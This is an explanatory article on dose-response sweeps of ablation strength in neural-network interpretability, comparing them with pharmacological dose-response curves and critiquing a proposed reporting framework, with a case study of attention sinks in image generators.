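# Dose-response curves for ablation strength in neural network interpretability, and the analogy with pharmacology

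## Background: ablation strength and the dose-response curve

Ablating part of a neural network means removing or replacing its output to see what changes. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained models work internally, mostly use ablation as an on-off test. They run the model intact, run it again with the part ablated, and compare the scores. But they can also move the part's output only some of the way from its normal value to its ablated value, or beyond it. Repeating the test at several of these strengths gives a curve instead of a single number.

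Pharmacologists have drawn similar curves for more than a century. A dose-response curve plots a drug's effect against the amount given. Several interpretability papers from 2025 and 2026 use the same name, and some also use much of the related vocabulary. How well the analogy fits depends a good deal on what the two axes measure, and the papers differ on both axes.

These ablations belong mostly to mechanistic interpretability. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes the field as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour. A part of a network may be active whenever a behaviour occurs without helping to cause it. Ablation is one of the standard ways to test whether the part contributes to the behaviour.

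### The parts of a transformer

Most of the networks studied are transformers, the design behind current language models and many image generators. A transformer language model splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and assigns each one a vector, a list of several hundred to tens of thousands of numbers. That vector is the first entry in the residual stream, a running total for each token position. Each layer takes the current total as input and adds its output to it. At any depth, the stream is therefore the sum of the original vector and the outputs of all earlier layers, as Elhage, Nanda and colleagues explain in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021).

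Attention layers alternate with multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers. An attention layer consists of several attention heads working in parallel, each of which moves information from one token's position to another's. An MLP layer works on one position at a time. Each of its neurons computes a single number, its activation, and adds a fixed direction, scaled by that number, to the stream. Because heads and neurons both add their output to the stream, *Weight Patching* (2026) uses both as its basic units of intervention.

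Because of this additive structure, ablating a head means removing one term from a sum. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) similarly notes that researchers can examine the contribution of one head or one MLP layer without having to interpret the entire model as a single nonlinear system. But the full effect of an ablation is more complicated than the subtraction, because later layers receive the altered sum and their own outputs change in turn.

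A programmer can also easily subtract the wrong thing. Software usually stacks the outputs of all the heads in a layer and multiplies the stack by one output matrix, so setting numbers to zero after that multiplication removes a mixture of heads. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compares this mistake with the correct procedure on a controlled copying task. The per-head effects from the two methods have a correlation of only 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads have no head in common.

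After the last layer, the model converts the stream into logits, one raw score for every token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more likely the model is to produce it next. Many experiments measure the difference between two logits. One task in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), uses the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which should end in "Mary". The logit difference, or margin, is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". At a margin of zero, the two names are equally likely, and at a margin of 3.0, "Mary" is about twenty times as likely as "John".

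### What goes in the place of the missing part

An ablation has to replace a component's output with other values, because the layers downstream still need input. Three replacements are common. Zero ablation uses zeros, mean ablation uses the component's average output over a set of reference inputs, and resample ablation uses the component's output on another input, drawn at random.

Zero ablation and mean ablation remove different parts of a head's output. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, splits that output into its reference mean and the variation around that mean. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the variation. A head that adds nearly the same large vector on every input would therefore seem important under zero ablation but unimportant under mean ablation. In the study's preliminary tests, mean ablation also distinguished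 poorly between groups of heads. Mean-ablating either a set of heads associated with reasoning or a set from the base model lowered a benchmark score from about 60 to about 50. *Thinking Sparks!* uses zero ablation, but notes that mean or counterfactual replacement is often preferable for narrow, tightly controlled sets of prompts.

Zero, mean and resample ablation can each push a network off-distribution, into internal states that it never produces on ordinary input and was not trained to handle. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) finds that units specialised for a task rarely rest at zero, so setting them to zero can create such a state. A mean can do the same. If a neuron's activation is near 2 on true statements and near 8 on false ones, hardly any single statement produces its average of 5. A resampled value is one that the part does produce, but it comes from a different input and may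 be inconsistent with everything else in the stream.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two sources of damage from ablation, which they call deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of information about the input. Spoofing occurs when the replacement carries information of its own, so that the model treats the input as a different one or receives signals so inconsistent that its later activations become incoherent. Researchers who want to know how much a component matters usually want to measure only the effect of deletion, but the measured drop in performance includes both.

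To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson use optimal ablation, which replaces a component with the constant that does the least damage. They compared it with other methods on the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 Small, a well-studied language model from 2019. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resample ablation and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. Because no constant carries information about the input, they attribute all the extra damage from the other methods to spoofing. By that reasoning, nearly nine-tenths of the damage from zero ablation of a typical component in this model is not due to lost information.

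Counterfactual ablation is a rival remedy. It takes the replacement value from a prompt that matches the original in almost everything except the fact under study, such as the same sentence with different names. Mueller and colleagues build their benchmark on such pairs, partly because the model's parts then take only values that they would have on some input. Li and Janson object that a value from such a similar prompt may still contain useful information about the original, and that suitable pairs may be difficult or impossible to find for certain tasks. "Full ablation" means a different intervention under each method, so we can't assume that the right-hand end of an ablation curve represents the same intervention in two papers.

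### Four scales that share the name "strength"

The scale closest to the everyday sense of partial removal is interpolation. If *a* stands for the ablation strength, the part's new value is

(1 − *a*) × original + *a* × replacement.

At *a* = 0 the value is unchanged, at *a* = 1 it is fully replaced, and above 1 it overshoots the replacement. When the replacement is zero, the formula multiplies the output by 1 − *a*. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) does this to a group of attention heads at strengths of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers* (2026), a study of image generators, uses a scale that runs the other way. Its strength parameter is a suppression ratio where zero means full ablation, so the intervention gets stronger as the ratio falls.

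When the replacement is a constant, increasing *a* shrinks the signal relative to everything else in the stream, but all of the information survives until *a* reaches exactly 1. Half strength therefore does not remove half of the information. For example, a neuron whose activations all shrink by 50% still distinguishes every input that it distinguished before, and in principle a later layer could scale the activations back up.

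A second scale is the size of added noise. The researcher adds random numbers to the part's output, and the dose is their standard deviation, ideally stated as a multiple of the output's normal spread. This scale starts at zero and has no upper limit. Li and Janson class noise as a partial ablation because the noisy value still depends on the input. Each draw of noise gives a somewhat different result, so every point on the curve has to be an average over many draws.

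Steering adds to a model's activations instead of removing part of them. The researcher takes a direction in the model's internal space, often the difference between its average activations on two contrasting sets of prompts, multiplies it by a coefficient and adds the result to the residual stream. The direction is called a steering vector, and the coefficient is the dose. The coefficient can be negative, and it has no upper limit. The size of the change also depends on the vector's length, so a coefficient of 8 on a short vector may change the activations less than a coefficient of 2 on a long one. The same change has less effect in a layer where the residual stream is large.

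The last scale is the number or fraction of units removed. *Learning Perceptual Rules in a Fragmented Visual World* (2026) uses this scale to study a model that fills in missing parts of images, including the illusory edges of a figure that people complete without effort. The experimenters zeroed each of the 128 attention heads in the model's decoder separately and ranked them by how much this degraded the completed boundary. They then removed the heads cumulatively, starting from the top of the ranking, and repeated the cumulative removal in 20 random orders for comparison. Removing heads in ranked order generally did more harm than removing the same number at random. An intervention of equal size on randomly chosen parts is called a matched random control.

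When an ablation curve is plotted against the number of heads removed, each head is either intact or gone, so the count is not a dose for any one head and the curve cannot show how a head would behave at half strength. The closest medical parallel would be a chart of how many patients in a ward have received a full dose, which can rise smoothly from zero to everyone even though no patient has taken half a dose. The curve also depends on the order in which heads are removed, unlike an interpolation curve for a single part. A flat stretch may mean that the first heads removed were unimportant, or that other heads were able to take over from them.

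### Performance retained, and the choice of a floor

The vertical axis usually shows a score under ablation as a share of the intact score. Written out, with *m*(*a*) for the score at strength *a*, the performance retained is

R(*a*) = (*m*(*a*) − floor) / (*m*(0) − floor).

The floor is the score at which the ability being measured is considered completely lost. For accuracy on four-option questions, a sensible floor is 25%, the expected accuracy from random guessing. For a margin, the choice is less obvious and matters more than one might expect.

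Suppose an intact model has a margin of 3.0, and ablating one head lowers it to 2.4 at half strength and 0.6 at full strength. With the floor at zero, R is 2.4 / 3.0 = 0.80 at half strength and 0.20 at full strength. If the fully ablated score is the floor instead, R is (2.4 − 0.6) / (3.0 − 0.6) = 0.75 at half strength and zero at full strength, as it would be for any head. Now suppose ablating a second head lowers the margin only to 2.975 at half strength and 2.9 at full strength. With its own fully ablated score as the floor, its curve also runs from 1 through 0.75 to 0, so the two heads look identical. With the floor at zero, the second head's R is still 0.97 at full strength, which shows that the head hardly matters.

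The second kind of floor forces every curve down to zero, which hides how small an effect is. It is useful for comparing the shapes of two curves when their sizes are already known. A paper that plots only this version leaves out the size of the effect, which is the more important number.

Mueller and colleagues use the same formula, which they call faithfulness, but with a floor that avoids the problem. They test circuits, small subnetworks that are supposed to carry out a task on their own, and their floor is the margin of the model with every component ablated. This floor is the same for every circuit, so stronger circuits score higher.

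A score can show the damage from ablation only if it has room to change. In the worked example, the margin falls by four-fifths but stays positive, so the model prefers the right name at every strength. On that prompt, a plot of accuracy would stay flat at 100%, while a plot of the margin would fall steeply. Damage can also be hidden when the model is already so bad at the task that its score can't get noticeably worse. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* lists whether the score has room to change among the things researchers seldom check, and reports that the log-probability of the correct continuation stayed graded in its tests.

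### The pharmacologist's curve

The equation that pharmacologists most often fit to such data goes back to 1910, when the physiologist Archibald Hill used it to describe how haemoglobin takes up oxygen. In its usual form it reads

E = Emax × C^n / (C^n + EC50^n).

E is the effect and C is the concentration of the drug. Emax is the largest effect the drug can produce, where the curve levels off. EC50 is the concentration that produces half of Emax. The exponent *n*, the Hill coefficient, sets how steeply the effect rises with concentration. For two values of *n*, the effect as a share of Emax is as follows.

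| Concentration, as a multiple of EC50 | Effect if n = 1 | Effect if n = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.1% | 0.01% |
| 0.5 | 33.3% | 5.9% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 66.7% | 94.1% |
| 10 | 90.9% | 99.99% |

Both columns pass through 50% at the EC50, whatever the steepness. With *n* = 1, the concentration has to rise 81-fold to carry the effect from 10% to 90% of its maximum. Noël (2020), in *Hill Coefficient and the “Concentration-Effect” Relationship*, rounds this range to a hundredfold and calls it the normal case. With *n* = 4, a threefold rise is enough. As *n* grows further, the curve approaches a step, but the equation still has no true threshold, because the effect is above zero at every concentration above zero. The threshold an experimenter reports is the lowest dose at which the effect can be distinguished from measurement noise.

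Pharmacologists normally put the logarithm of the dose on the horizontal axis, so that each tenfold increase takes up the same width. On an ordinary axis, the curve for *n* = 1 is steepest at zero and flattens from there, with no S shape. Alfred Joseph Clark was the first to observe that a logarithmic axis turns this hyperbola into an S with a nearly straight middle section, according to *When I Use a Word . . . A V Hill and concentration-effect curves* (Aronson, 2019). *Sharpness Characterizes Hill Functions* (Stephan, 2026) proves that on a natural-logarithm axis the steepest slope, as a share of Emax, is exactly *n*/4 and falls at the EC50. Interpolation strength in ablation experiments starts from zero, which a logarithmic axis cannot show, and evenly spaced steps such as 0, 0.25 and 0.5 suit an ordinary axis. An S on an ablation plot with an ordinary axis is therefore a different shape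 from an S on a pharmacologist's logarithmic plot.

Potency and efficacy are separate features of a dose-response curve. Potency is how little drug is needed for a given effect, shown by the curve's position along the dose axis. Efficacy is how large the effect can become, shown by the height of the plateau. Aronson illustrates the difference with experiments in which R. P. Stephenson used a series of related salts to contract strips of guinea-pig intestine. The butyl, hexyl and ethyl salts all produced the same maximum contraction, but butyl did so at the lowest concentrations and ethyl at the highest, so they differed only in potency. The heptyl, octyl and nonyl salts did not reach that maximum at any concentration. With the decyl salt, contraction increased up to a concentration of about 10⁻⁵ molar and decreased at higher concentrations. The Hill equation cannot describe a curve that rises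 and then falls, whatever its parameter values.

For an inhibitor, the corresponding half-effect dose is the IC50, the concentration that cuts activity by half. The curve slopes downward, and the share of activity remaining at concentration C is 1 / (1 + (C/IC50)^n). This form most resembles a plot of retained performance. Noël (2022), in *Affinity vs. potency and their constants (Kd and Ki) vs. parameters*, insists that EC50 and IC50 are parameters, not constants of nature. The EC50 varies with the tissue, for example with its number of spare receptors, and the IC50 varies with the identity and amount of the substance the inhibitor must counteract. The half-effect dose of an ablation presumably varies in the same way with the prompts and the replacement value.

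"Half" is ambiguous in the same way as the floor. *Dose-Response Analysis Using R*, a guide to statistical software for these curves, distinguishes a relative half-effect dose, where the response is halfway between the curve's own upper and lower limits, from an absolute one, where it is halfway on a fixed scale. For the head whose ablation takes the margin from 3.0 to 0.6, the relative halfway point is a margin of 1.8, and the absolute one, with zero as the floor, is 1.5. For the head whose ablation lowers the margin only to 2.9, the relative halfway point is 2.95, and there is no absolute half-effect dose because the margin never falls to 1.5.

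The parameters describe data, but they do not identify a mechanism without further evidence. Binding at a single site gives the equation with *n* = 1, but for larger values the equation has served mainly as an empirical fit since Hill. Noël warns against treating the coefficient as the number of binding sites. A coefficient above 1 can result from binding at one site promoting binding at another, as well as from irreversible binding or nonspecific effects.

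The vertical axis of a dose-response curve can show a graded or a quantal response. A graded response varies in size within a single case, as the force of a muscle contraction does. A quantal response either happens or does not, so its curve shows the proportion of cases in which it happened at each dose. IUPAC's glossary entry *dose-response and dose-effect relationships* uses "dose-response" only for the quantal curve and calls the graded one a dose-effect curve, though few authors keep to this. Applying a cut-off turns a graded response into a quantal one. For example, Pharmacology Canada's *Quantal Dose Response Curve* counts a patient on a diabetes drug as a responder if blood glucose falls by 1 mmol/L. In a language model, the margin on one prompt is graded, and the share of prompts that the model still answers correctly is quantal. The two are easy to confuse on a plot because a smooth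 average can come from prompts on which the answer flips abruptly.

### Earlier curves of retained performance

Machine-learning researchers plotted performance against damage well before any of them called the damage a dose. In the early curves, they damaged the model's inputs. In 2015 Sebastian Bach, Wojciech Samek and colleagues tested heatmaps meant to show which pixels an image classifier relies on. They altered the pixels in order of their supposed importance and plotted how fast the classifier's score fell. A good heatmap should produce a steep fall. The same year, Samek's group extended the method from single pixels to small regions and used the area over the curve as a summary score.

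By 2018 Ari Morcos and colleagues, then at DeepMind, had made the same kind of plot for units inside the network. They removed increasing numbers of randomly chosen units from image classifiers and measured the accuracy. It fell sooner in networks that had memorised random labels than in networks that had learned something general. Noise became widely known as a form of ablation through causal tracing, which Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues introduced in 2022 to find where a language model stores facts. They added Gaussian noise to the tokens that name a subject, which disrupted the model's answer, and then restored internal states one at a time to see which ones recovered the answer. Their main experiments used one fixed noise level, or dose, so they did not produce a dose-response curve.

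Circuit-size curves reverse the horizontal axis of the removal plot, so that it shows how much of the network a circuit keeps. Everything outside the circuit is ablated, and the vertical axis shows faithfulness. In the 2025 benchmark, Mueller and colleagues sample ten sizes, from 0.1% of the connections between components up to all of them, and summarize each curve with two areas. The first is the area under the curve, and the second is the area between the curve and the line at 1, where the circuit exactly matches the full model. They need both because a circuit can score above 1 if it leaves out parts that work against the right answer, which raises the first area but counts as an error in the second. Both areas use a linear scale for the fraction of connections, so half of their width lies between a circuit with half the connections and the full model. The benchmark samples that range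 only at its two ends.

All of these plots remain in use. *Learning Perceptual Rules in a Fragmented Visual World* (October 2026) removes parts cumulatively in ranked order and uses random orders for comparison. Sweeps that vary the ablation strength on one fixed set of parts are newer and are often secondary to the main experiment. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (July 2026), for example, removes the chosen heads completely in its main experiment and includes a five-step sweep as a check in an appendix, under the heading of a dose response.

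## A proposal to report ablations the way pharmacologists report drugs

The website Mechanistic Validity proposes moving strength sweeps from the appendix into the main evidence. It sets standards for claims of the form "component C implements computation T in model M". Its central taxonomy gives an update date of 16 May 2026 but lists no author or institution. The framework sorts existing measuring methods under five kinds of validity and adds no new methods. It takes its standards for four of the five kinds from philosophy of science, neuroscience, pharmacology and measurement theory.

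The framework takes its standards for external validity from pharmacology. These cover how large an effect is, at what intervention strength it appears and how far it generalises. One of the six criteria is "graded response", which requires an effect to grow with the strength of the intervention. The framework ranks claims in five tiers, from "proposed" to "validated", but it is unclear how a missing dose-response curve affects a claim's rank. The pharmacology lens requires a graded response for the fourth tier, while the list of tiers in Mechanistic Validity's *Verdicts* omits this requirement.

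### What to measure

According to Mechanistic Validity's *External Validity*, most interpretability papers report a single ablation strength, usually full ablation. The framework proposes instead to sweep the interpolation strength *a* from 0 to 1 and plot two scores on the same axes, one for the target task and one for an ability that the intervention should not affect. For a steering vector, the coefficient takes the place of *a*.

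The researcher then reads off the threshold and the start of the plateau for the target task, and the off-target onset, which is the strength at which the other ability starts to decline. The range from the threshold to the off-target onset is the therapeutic window, which in medicine means the doses that help a patient without doing serious harm. Mechanistic Validity treats a wide window as evidence that the intervention acts on a specific mechanism. If there is no window, any dose strong enough to affect the target task also damages the other ability.

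Mechanistic Validity sets different minimums for the number of ablation strengths on different pages. On the pharmacology lens page, the minimum is five, and seven is preferred. In *Criterion E2 — Graded Response*, the minimum is seven, and a paper that tests only one or two strengths does not meet the criterion. In *External Validity*, the minimum is five, with the addition of a statistical test discussed below. Under the framework, researchers should also name the ablation method and check that the target's own activations changed.

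A sweep can separate cases that look the same at full strength. Suppose that fully ablating either of two heads lowers the margin by 2.4. Most of the loss occurs by *a* = 0.25 for the first head, but hardly any occurs before *a* = 0.9 for the second. Testing only *a* = 1 would make the two heads look equally important. Under the framework, the first pattern suggests a specific mechanism with little redundancy, while the second suggests that the intervention is overriding the network by force. These are rules of thumb, and the framework includes no experiment that tests them.

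Even with a full curve, it can be unclear whether a head that does little damage when ablated is unimportant or whether other parts are compensating for its loss. The framework's analogy is with a 1983 model by the pharmacologists James Black and Paul Leff, in which a drug's effect depends on both the drug and the tissue's capacity to respond. Under the framework, researchers should also run the proposed circuit alone, with everything else ablated, to separate a component's own contribution from the rest of the network's compensation. A further complication is that mean ablation can amount to a different dose on each pair of prompts, as *Every Ablation Is a Dose* shows.

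### An invented example

The pharmacology lens includes a worked example with made-up numbers. A researcher has found a direction in a model's activations that carries information about subject-verb agreement, such as whether "the keys" should take "is" or "are". The researcher adds this direction at every token, at six strengths, and records accuracy on agreement questions and perplexity on ordinary text. Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts the next token. The last column below divides the gain in accuracy by the rise in perplexity.

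| Steering strength | Agreement accuracy | Perplexity | Accuracy gain / perplexity rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.1% | 18.4 | – |
| 0.5 | 63.0% | 18.5 | 9.0 |
| 1 | 65.4% | 18.7 | 11.0 |
| 2 | 69.2% | 19.1 | 10.1 |
| 5 | 71.8% | 21.3 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 71.9% | 26.7 | 1.2 |
| 20 | 68.1% | 41.2 | 0.3 |

Mechanistic Validity puts the threshold at about 1, and both the plateau and the off-target onset at about 5. It calls the resulting therapeutic window, from 1 to 5, narrow.

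These readings depend on how many sentences the researcher tests and how much damage they accept. With 1,000 test sentences, an accuracy of 62% has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, so the gain of 0.9 points at strength 0.5 could easily be chance. With 100,000 sentences, the same gain would be unmistakable, and the threshold would drop to 0.5 or lower. Perplexity rises by 4% at strength 2 and 16% at strength 5, so a researcher who wants to keep the rise below 5% would have to set the upper end of the window somewhere between those strengths, where the example has no data.

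Still, the example is a good reason to measure both accuracy and perplexity. At strength 20, accuracy is 6.0 points above the unsteered model's, close to the 7.1-point gain at strength 2, but perplexity has more than doubled. Reporting only accuracy at strength 20 would make a badly damaged model look like a success.

### The selectivity index

The framework's selectivity index measures how specific an effect is by dividing the on-task effect by the off-task effect. At strength 2, the index is 7.1 / 0.7, or about 10. The framework's rule is to take the index at the threshold, which would be strength 1 and give 11, but the difference hardly matters here. Under conventions that the framework attributes to drug development, an index below 10 is not selective, above 100 is acceptable and above 1,000 is excellent. The example is therefore right at the boundary of selectivity.

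The comparison doesn't work, because 7.1 is in percentage points of accuracy and 0.7 is in units of perplexity. Even for the same model at the same ablation strength, their ratio depends on how the researcher writes the two scores. If accuracy is a fraction, the gain is 0.071 and the index is 0.1. If the researcher keeps accuracy in percentage points but uses the natural logarithm of perplexity, as is common in machine learning, the off-task change is 0.037 and the index is about 190. Using the percentage change in each score gives an index of 3.0.

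Selectivity ratios for drugs usually avoid this problem by dividing the concentration that produces a given effect on an unwanted target by the concentration that produces the same effect on the intended one. The units cancel, and a ratio of 100 means that it takes a hundred times as much drug to affect the unwanted target equally. The nearest available equivalent in the agreement example is the off-target onset divided by the threshold, which is 5 / 1 = 5. A ratio of half-effect doses would be closer, but perplexity is still rising at strength 20, so it has no plateau from which to calculate a half-effect dose.

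Comparing two tasks that are scored the same way would solve the problem of units. Mechanistic Validity's *Criterion E3 — Selectivity* recommends a control task that is related to the target task and about equally difficult for the intact model. For subject-verb agreement it suggests Greater-Than, where the model must complete a span of years with a later year, but the worked example uses general perplexity. An unrelated control is also too easy to pass, since a head that handles grammar in general may have no effect on arithmetic.

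Even with matching units, the sources set different thresholds. *Criterion E3* accepts a ratio of 2, while *External Validity* requires more than 3. Mechanistic Validity's *Verdict Tier 2* lists an index above 10 as one way for a claim to show the specificity it needs for the third tier. An index of 4 would therefore meet the first two thresholds but not the last. The ratio also becomes unstable when the off-task effect is small. If the off-task change in the example were 0.1 instead of 0.7, the index would rise from 10 to 71, even if both off-task values were within measurement error.

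Reporting the two effects separately avoids these problems. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) does this for circuits in five main models. It reports the drop in accuracy for every pair of tasks, so all the drops are in the same units. However, all the ablations are at full strength, so the results show how specific the damage is at one dose, but not whether a lower dose would be more specific.

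### Must a real mechanism have a threshold?

*Criterion E2* requires the effect to grow steadily with ablation strength and to have a visible threshold and plateau, which is stricter than its name suggests. Mechanistic Validity states the threshold claim without qualification: "A real mechanism has a threshold; random noise does not."

In contrast, another page of the Mechanistic Validity framework, *A04 — Woodward Interventionism*, describes a test that adds random noise to a component at 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 times the standard deviation of its activations. The page draws on the philosopher James Woodward's 2003 argument that a causal relationship should hold across a range of interventions, not just at one setting. The component passes if the output gets worse smoothly and steadily as the noise grows. If the curve has a threshold, the page describes the causal relationship as "fragile or confounded".

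Suppose noise of 0.5 and 1 standard deviations leaves the score unchanged, and the score falls at 2 and further at 4. This threshold counts in the component's favour under *Criterion E2* but against it in the noise test. If the score instead fell in proportion to the noise, both results would be reversed. A proportional response could occur, since some neurons, covered in a later section, have a measured response that is a straight line with no threshold.

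One way to reconcile the two pages is to use the lens's definition of a threshold, the smallest strength with a reliable effect. A straight line also has a threshold in that sense, because very small effects disappear into measurement error. But the threshold would then depend partly on the number of test prompts, and it wouldn't distinguish a real mechanism from random damage, which also becomes detectable at some dose. Another way is to apply one rule to steering, which *Criterion E2* uses as its standard test, and the other to noise, but neither page explains why a mechanism should have a threshold under one intervention and not the other. Woodward's principle doesn't obviously rule out thresholds, since a relationship with a threshold can be stable and repeatable.

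The requirement for a plateau has a clearer rationale. According to *Criterion E2*, a specific intervention has no further effect once it has saturated its mechanism, whereas general disruption keeps making everything worse. A curve that only rises fits either explanation. But general disruption can also level off, for example when accuracy falls to chance. And with interpolation, the usual sweep stops at *a* = 1, so a curve may end before it reaches a plateau. The pages also differ on the order of events, since under the lens the plateau should come before any off-target damage, but under *Criterion E2* it should come after.

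The statistical test in *External Validity* doesn't help much. It requires a curve that never falls as strength increases, with an R² above 0.8, meaning the fitted curve explains more than 80% of the variation in the effect. The lens recommends fitting the Hill equation. A Hill curve is almost straight between 0 and 1 when *n* = 1 and the half-effect strength is far above 1, and it is almost a step when *n* is very large. Straight lines and steps can both pass easily, so a good fit is not evidence of a plateau. The requirement that the curve never fall would also exclude the framework's own worked example, where accuracy drops from 71.9% to 68.1% between strengths 10 and 20. *External Validity* does recognise that strong interventions can cause such a reversal, for instance by activating backup mechanisms, and it tells researchers to report it.

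### The dose gradient as evidence of causation

The idea that a dose gradient supports a causal claim is much older than interpretability research. In 1965 the British epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill (not the Hill of the Hill equation) listed nine considerations for judging whether an association is causal, including one he called the biological gradient. *Verdicts* cites his list as one source for its system of tiers and notes that he did not intend it as a checklist.

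Hill's example was smoking. The death rate from lung cancer rises linearly with the number of cigarettes smoked per day, and he thought this added "a very great deal" to the simpler finding that smokers die of it more often (quoted in Shimonovich, Pearce and colleagues, 2020, *Assessing causality in epidemiology*). A linear rise has no threshold or plateau, so Hill's example would fail *Criterion E2*.

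Shimonovich and colleagues think that epidemiologists tend to overrate the dose-response gradient, since confounding can easily produce one. In their simplified example, overcrowding leads to both heavier drinking and more tuberculosis, so tuberculosis rises with alcohol consumption even if alcohol has no effect on the disease. GRADE, the most widely used system for rating medical evidence, allows a gradient to raise the rating of observational studies by one level. Randomised trials already start at the highest rating.

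Ablation is more like a trial than like Hill's data. The experimenter sets the dose and runs the same prompts at every strength, so no hidden factor can be driving both the dose and the outcome. If performance changes at even one strength, the intervention caused the change, so a gradient adds little evidence of causation. It remains uncertain whether the damage is specific to the proposed mechanism. A gradient alone is weak evidence that it is, because generic damage also tends to grow with dose. Adding enough noise to almost any important part of a network will ruin its output.

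Comparing the chosen heads with a matched random control helps distinguish specific damage from generic damage. If ablating the chosen heads does no more damage than ablating random ones at each strength, the gradient is not evidence of anything specific to the chosen heads. The random heads should match the chosen ones in the size of the change as well as in number, because ablating ten heads with small outputs is a weaker dose than ablating ten with large outputs.

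An off-target measure helps detect heads that nearly every task depends on. Ablating such a head will easily do more damage than a random control, even though the head may have no special role in the task under study. Mechanistic Validity's *Criterion I3 — Specificity* therefore requires the ablation to damage the target task substantially more than it damages a control task at equal strength.

The framework includes both comparisons, but not together in a sweep. The reporting rule in *Criterion E2* covers on-task and off-task scores at every strength, but not random controls. *Verdict Tier 2* requires a random set of the same size, but not a sweep. The lens includes a selectivity index for random components, measured at the threshold. A researcher could follow all of these rules and still have no curve for the random control. *Conditional Co-Ablation* includes one in its five-step sweep,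 and the curve for the random heads is nearly flat.

### The case for sweeping anyway

The best argument for the proposal is that researchers know little about the dose-response curves of even famous circuits. In 2022 Kevin Wang and colleagues identified 26 attention heads in GPT-2 Small that carry out the Mary-and-John task. Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* calls this the most thoroughly analysed circuit in the field, but describes its dose-response curve as "two endpoints with no interior", because researchers had tested the heads intact and fully ablated, with no systematic sweep between. They also had little evidence on side effects. In the case study's grid of three circuits and four tasks, only one of the twelve cells is filled in, the effect of the Mary-and-John circuit on its own task.

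The case study's second endpoint, an 87% drop in the logit difference under full ablation, is less certain than the case study suggests. Elsewhere, the same page gives 87% as the share of the logit difference that the circuit retains when everything outside it is ablated. Ablating the circuit and leaving the rest of the network in place is a different experiment and may give a different result. The retained share also depends on the ablation method, and falls below 50% under some alternatives to mean ablation.

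A sweep would fill this gap with little compute and no retraining. Testing seven strengths takes about seven times as many runs of the model as testing one, and the off-target scores require a similar number of runs for each extra task. The reporting rule also does not depend on the doubtful claim about thresholds. *Criterion E2* lets a researcher report that no threshold or plateau appeared, if the paper offers an explanation. A straight line would then count as a result worth publishing, even though it fails the pass condition.

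Others have made similar requests. In *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, Bugaud proposes that researchers register a prediction before generating the test data, intervene with proper controls and a dose-response analysis, and then test whether the claim holds on unfamiliar data. The sweep in *Conditional Co-Ablation* appeared two months after the framework's May update and covers three intermediate ablation strengths for one group of heads in the circuit for the Mary-and-John task.

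## Attention sinks in image generators: a flat curve at every strength

An attention sink is a token that draws a large share of a model's attention regardless of its content. For each token, an attention head assigns weights to the other tokens and sums their value vectors, which carry the information they pass on, in proportion to those weights. A function called softmax makes the weights add up to one, so the head still assigns attention when no token has useful information to pass on. In language models that write one token at a time, much of this attention goes to the first token. These models are highly sensitive to the removal of their sinks, according to *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Language Models* (2026).

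In *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers* (May 2026), Fangzheng Wu and Brian Summa tested whether image generators also depend on their sinks. They worked mainly with Stable Diffusion 3, a diffusion transformer that refines random noise into an image, here over 20 steps. Text and image tokens attend to each other in both directions throughout. The sinks move between steps, so Wu and Summa identified the sink for each head at each step as the token receiving the most attention on average. In layer 12, where attention was most concentrated, the top token received about 9.5% of it and was almost always a text token.

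### The score path and the value path

Wu and Summa suppressed sinks in two ways. On the score path, they added log η to the sink's score before the softmax, where η is the suppression ratio. This multiplies the sink's weight by η and then rescales all the weights so that they add up to one again. A sink with weight *w* ends up with

*w*′ = η*w* / (η*w* + 1 − *w*).

If 9.5% of a token's attention goes to the sink, that share falls to 5.0% at η = 0.5, 1.0% at η = 0.1 and zero at η = 0. The attention removed from the sink is spread across the other tokens.

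The value-path intervention changes the sink's value vector and keeps the attention weights the same. Wu and Summa replaced the vector with the average value vector, with zeros, or with a mixture of the original and the average. This tests whether the sink's content matters without sending more attention to other tokens.

The score-path sweep used ratios of 0.5, 0.25, 0.1, 0.01 and 0, so it included no intervention weaker than halving. For each of 32 prompts, Wu and Summa generated images with and without suppression from the same random seed and compared their scores on CLIP-T and ImageReward. CLIP-T measures how well an image matches its prompt, using a model trained to pair images with captions. ImageReward is a model trained to predict which images people prefer. Wu and Summa calculated 95% intervals for the mean difference with a bootstrap, which resampled the 32 differences with replacement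 1,000 times and recorded how much the mean varied.

| Suppression ratio η | Change in CLIP-T, thousandths (95% interval) | Change in ImageReward, thousandths (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.2 (−2.3 to +1.7) | −2.4 (−32.4 to +26.5) |
| 0.25 | −0.4 (−3.1 to +1.7) | −14.2 (−75.4 to +30.4) |
| 0.1 | +0.9 (−2.2 to +4.1) | −38.7 (−134.5 to +23.0) |
| 0.01 | +0.3 (−2.3 to +2.8) | −28.3 (−125.8 to +29.0) |
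| 0 | −0.1 (−3.4 to +2.5) | −30.3 (−119.5 to +29.1) |

All ten intervals include zero, and so do all the intervals in the value-path sweep. Wu and Summa call a curve "practically flat" if every interval includes zero and every mean change is smaller than 0.002 for CLIP-T and 0.05 for ImageReward. Both sweeps meet that definition.

### What the flat curve adds, and what the intervals leave open

Suppressing a sink might lose some information but also free attention for more useful tokens, and at a single strength these two effects could cancel, giving a null result. Cancellation is less likely to explain a flat curve across five strengths, because the two effects would have to match at each one. The sweep also tests whether partial suppression does harm that full suppression does not, which would show up as a curve that falls and then recovers.

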